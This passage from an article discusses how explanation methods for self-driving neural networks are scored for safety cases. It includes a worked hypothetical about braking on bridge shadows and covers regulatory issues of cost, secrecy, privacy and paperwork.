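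The researchers turn each relevant clause into a criterion. From the passages on causes and effects, for example, they derive the criterion that the output must contain a directed path from an input condition to hazardous behaviour. They then ask whether a method's type of output could meet it in principle. A method scores 2 if it could, 1 if it could in part and 0 if it could not. They repeat this for 19 criteria, spread over seven stages of a system's life from hazard identification to incident investigation. The totals for six methods are:

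| Method | Meets the criterion | Meets it in part | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual explanation | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Model's written reasons | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| GradCAM heat map | 2 | 3 | 14 |

To decide whether a stage needs a causal method, they compare the best causal score with the best score among the other four methods:

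gap = (best causal score − best other score) / (2 × number of criteria)

Hazard identification has four criteria and a maximum score of 8. The structural causal model scores 8 and the next best method, counterfactual explanation, scores 3, a gap of 62.5% of the maximum. The gap is 50% for incident investigation and for data management. The researchers consider causal methods necessary at any stage where the gap is at least 30%. The causal model does not outscore the best alternative at any other stage. SHAP is acceptable for setting safety requirements and for verification, while heat maps are acceptable only for verification. Written reasons do as well as causal models for monitoring a car while it drives.

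Two surveys of explanation methods for automated driving, one covering 84 papers, recorded no use of structural causal models or causal tracing, so makers had no established practice to adopt.

### How far to rely on one scorecard

The scores measure only the type of output, so a causal model full of wrong links still gets full marks for containing links. Priyadershi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and show how serious it is with a trial on one NVIDIA driving model under seven kinds of disturbance. At their main statistical threshold, the fitted causal model linked brightness, darkness and noise to changes in the planned path but missed fog, motion blur, rain and blocked sensors. When they tried to identify the root cause from its later effects, they were right 30.4% of the time, no better than the 30.8% expected from always naming the most common cause.

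In one scene, the car was slowly approaching a stop signal when a change in brightness caused a large error in its planned path. SHAP ranked brightness eighth among the possible factors. The causal model identified a later symptom, and the model's written reason did not change. The acceptable kind of output therefore did not help find the cause.

A much simpler method did better. The researchers compared the planned paths for clean and disturbed versions of the scenes and found an effect for all seven disturbances. They class this as correlational evidence, which seems too modest. They added the disturbances themselves, so the comparison is an experiment, and it shows that each disturbance changed the path. It doesn't show the steps in between, but it measures the size of an effect, which is one of the things the researchers think a safety case needs. A maker can do this without fitting a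 causal model.

The criteria also depend on how "causal" in the standards is interpreted. The researchers take it to mean what would happen if someone intervened and changed one thing. An engineer might take it to mean a well-reasoned account of how a fault leads to a hazard, in which case more methods would pass. The researchers all work for NVIDIA, which sells driving technology, and they scored the methods themselves. They plan to have outside experts repeat the scoring. Until then, the scorecard is useful mainly as a warning against submitting a ranked list where the safety case needs a causal chain. It can't be used to certify that a causal model is good enough.

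### One claim and its doubts

Suppose a manufacturer's end-to-end self-driving cars have been braking on empty motorways. Its engineers used heat maps to identify bridge shadows as the suspected cause, then retrained the network. They now want to show that the problem is solved, and the safety case includes the claim "Bridge shadows do not make the car brake hard." In 1,000 recorded approaches to sunlit bridges, the old network braked hard 40 times. With the shadow edited out, it braked hard 4 times. These figures are invented, but the rows of the table follow the four criteria for hazard identification.

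| What the maker has to show | Its evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A chain from trigger to hazard | The shadow changes the network's output, the car brakes, and the driver behind has too little time | Nobody knows what happens inside the network between the shadow and the braking |
| The size of the effect | Removing the shadow cuts hard braking from 4% to 0.4% | The network may react to traces of the editing |
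| That something else is not the cause | With the glare edited out and the shadow left in, the car still brakes 39 times | Glare may matter on wet roads, which the recordings lack |
| A list of triggering conditions | Shadows of bridges, signs and trees, from complaints and fleet data | A trigger may exist that no car has yet met |

The heat map appears nowhere in the evidence. It suggested where to look, and the edited recordings did the rest.

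The maker then tests the new network on 3,000 fresh approaches, and it never brakes needlessly. If an event never occurs in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Here that limit is 3/3,000, or one in a thousand, so a fleet that passes 50,000 sunlit bridges a day might still brake needlessly up to 50 times a day. To bring that limit down to one a day, the maker would need 150,000 approaches without needless braking, on roads like those the fleet uses.

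If the repair taught the network to ignore dark patches under bridges, it might also ignore a person in dark clothes standing there. The safety case therefore needs a second claim about dark obstacles, with its own tests. After approval, the fleet's reports will show whether both claims hold, as long as needless braking must be reported.

### Cost, secrecy, privacy and paperwork

These rules are expensive to comply with, and they favour large firms because a company needs audits, a safety case and a monitoring system whether it runs 200 cars or 20,000. Mutual recognition offsets some of the cost by letting a maker use one approval in many countries.

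Companies also object that a safety case would reveal how their systems work. The UN rules largely avoid this problem by having companies submit the documents to an authority instead of publishing them. Under NHTSA's reporting order, a company can ask the agency to keep its description of a crash confidential. This secrecy does little harm when the authority examines the material well, but an outside researcher or an injured driver can't check whether it did.

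Privacy is a harder problem because investigators may need the details that identify people. Cameras on cars film people who never agreed to it, which is a good reason to keep only the images from a few seconds around an event. Rules for ordinary event data recorders are more cautious. One rule on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law, excludes the vehicle's identification number, its location, information about the driver, and the date and time. With only a recorder that omitted the time, the Tempe investigators could not have checked the operator's account against streaming records. A better compromise would be to record the time and restrict who may read it.

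The most serious objection is that a company can produce excellent documents for an unsafe car, as has happened with aircraft. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol plane caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board, although contractors and officials had recently completed a safety case for the type. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that they had missed the dangers behind the fire, largely because they assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm it. Carmakers face the same temptation, and the pressure to meet a launch date adds to it.

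A capable authority can counter this by looking for evidence against the claims, choosing its own tests and comparing the safety case with reports from the road. But a car approved in one country can be sold in others. During drafting, Switzerland asked whether a provision on the powers of approval authorities also covered authorities that receive an approval from abroad. Britain's representative answered that it covered only the authority granting the approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The quality of inspection in one country may therefore determine which cars are allowed on the roads in dozens of others.
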